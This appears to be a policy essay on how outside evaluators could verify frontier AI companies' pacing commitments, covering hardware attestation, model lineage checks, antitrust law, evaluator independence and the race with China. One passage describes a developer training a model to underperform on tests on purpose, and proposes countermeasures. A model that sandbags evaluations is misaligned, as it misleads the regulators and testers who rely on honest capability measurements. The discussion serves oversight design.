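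Some of this checking could happen without people reading private records. A protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, can certify which program ran. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors would be enough for rules within one country, and that these methods could make the checks harder to cheat. An international agreement would need stronger checks built into the hardware, because a government has more means than a company to tamper with its own data centres.

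To confirm lineage, an evaluator could compare the parameters of Models A and B, which would probably be similar enough to show that B started from A. This would not work for a distilled student model, for which the evaluator would need the training data or the records of how the developer produced it.

Government testers can measure capability without knowing how a developer trained the model, which makes them the easiest checkers for a company to accept. But they only see the version they receive, so someone inside the company has to confirm that its researchers are using the same one, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. A developer could also train a model to underperform on purpose. To counter this, the AI Futures Project proposes fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks and having automated auditors search the company's research for such training.

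Even embedded evaluators could only estimate how much a model contributed, because records show which model was used in a job but not whether a researcher would have had the same idea without it. The evaluators also depend on the company to give them access. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic and OpenAI have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. He also expects that companies could meet a legal requirement for risk reports while revealing little.

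Anthropic's 14-day wait should be one of the easier promises to check. The company could log every job that uses the new model and let an evaluator inspect the log, including jobs the company classified as safety work. Tech Trenches found no commitment to do this. It also complained about Anthropic's decision to postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Outsiders had never seen the original schedule, so they have only the company's word for the length of the delay. If developers gave an evaluator their planned dates in advance, later claims of delay would be easy to verify.

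### Objections

Commercial secrecy is the main practical obstacle, as the redactions in METR's study showed. An evaluator who later joins a competitor could bring knowledge of a new training method with them. But a regulator needs to know whether the compute was within the limit, when training ended, or whether the index rose by more than five points, and rarely needs the method itself. An evaluator with full access could answer these questions and publish the answers without the evidence. The public would still have to trust the evaluator, so a second team should be able to repeat the most important checks.

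Antitrust law is a problem for any limit that companies negotiate among themselves. The Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, can apply when competitors agree to restrict output or slow innovation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement, and that existing exemptions for cooperative research give only partial protection. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

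Much of what the proposals require doesn't need an exemption. Anthropic's 14-day wait involves no agreement with a competitor, and if a law sets the limit, companies don't have to negotiate one. Each company could also send its measurements only to a regulator, so its competitors wouldn't learn how far ahead its unreleased models are. An exemption would matter mainly for a voluntary agreement made before Congress acts.

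Governments could misuse the power to block models. Tech Trenches reports that the analyst Ben Thompson thought the September plan was mostly aimed at political control of AI. The AI Futures Project considers its own risk ceiling especially vulnerable to such misuse, because an official could press assessors to fail a company the government disliked, and the company could not prove bias. Minimum shares of compute apply equally to every frontier company, and a breach is easier to prove. This is a strong argument for simple numerical rules, even though a good risk assessment would measure something closer to what the public cares about.

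The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei replies that his law would cover only companies at the frontier and that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. Limiting the law in this way protects small companies until they come close to the leaders, when the extra cost may hurt most. The burden on a newcomer also depends on the rule chosen. If it had no customers, it could not use 70% of its compute to serve them and would have to leave chips idle. A nine-month lag would be easier to meet, provided the newcomer could do its research with older models from other companies.

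The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic is to pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to the magazine. These ties are a reason for a regulator to choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry, or to set up a neutral scorekeeper like CBO, though they don't show that any finding was wrong.

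The last objection is that a slowdown in the United States would help China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by about four to eight months, but that Chinese developers would need around a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese developers rely on American models and algorithms. It argues that the United States could use some of this time and speed up again if its lead became too small. Slower development would also leave more time to protect models from theft. Amodei adds that export controls on chips can help preserve the lead. Chinese cooperation seems uncertain at best. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

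If Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones, as these estimates suggest, they are better than American models from nine months ago. Under the nine-month lag, Chinese researchers who ignored the rule could therefore have better AI assistants than American companies were allowed to use. A US regulator who relied on the lead would also have to keep measuring it. Testers can run the models that Chinese companies release but not their unreleased ones, so the true lead may be smaller than the measured one.
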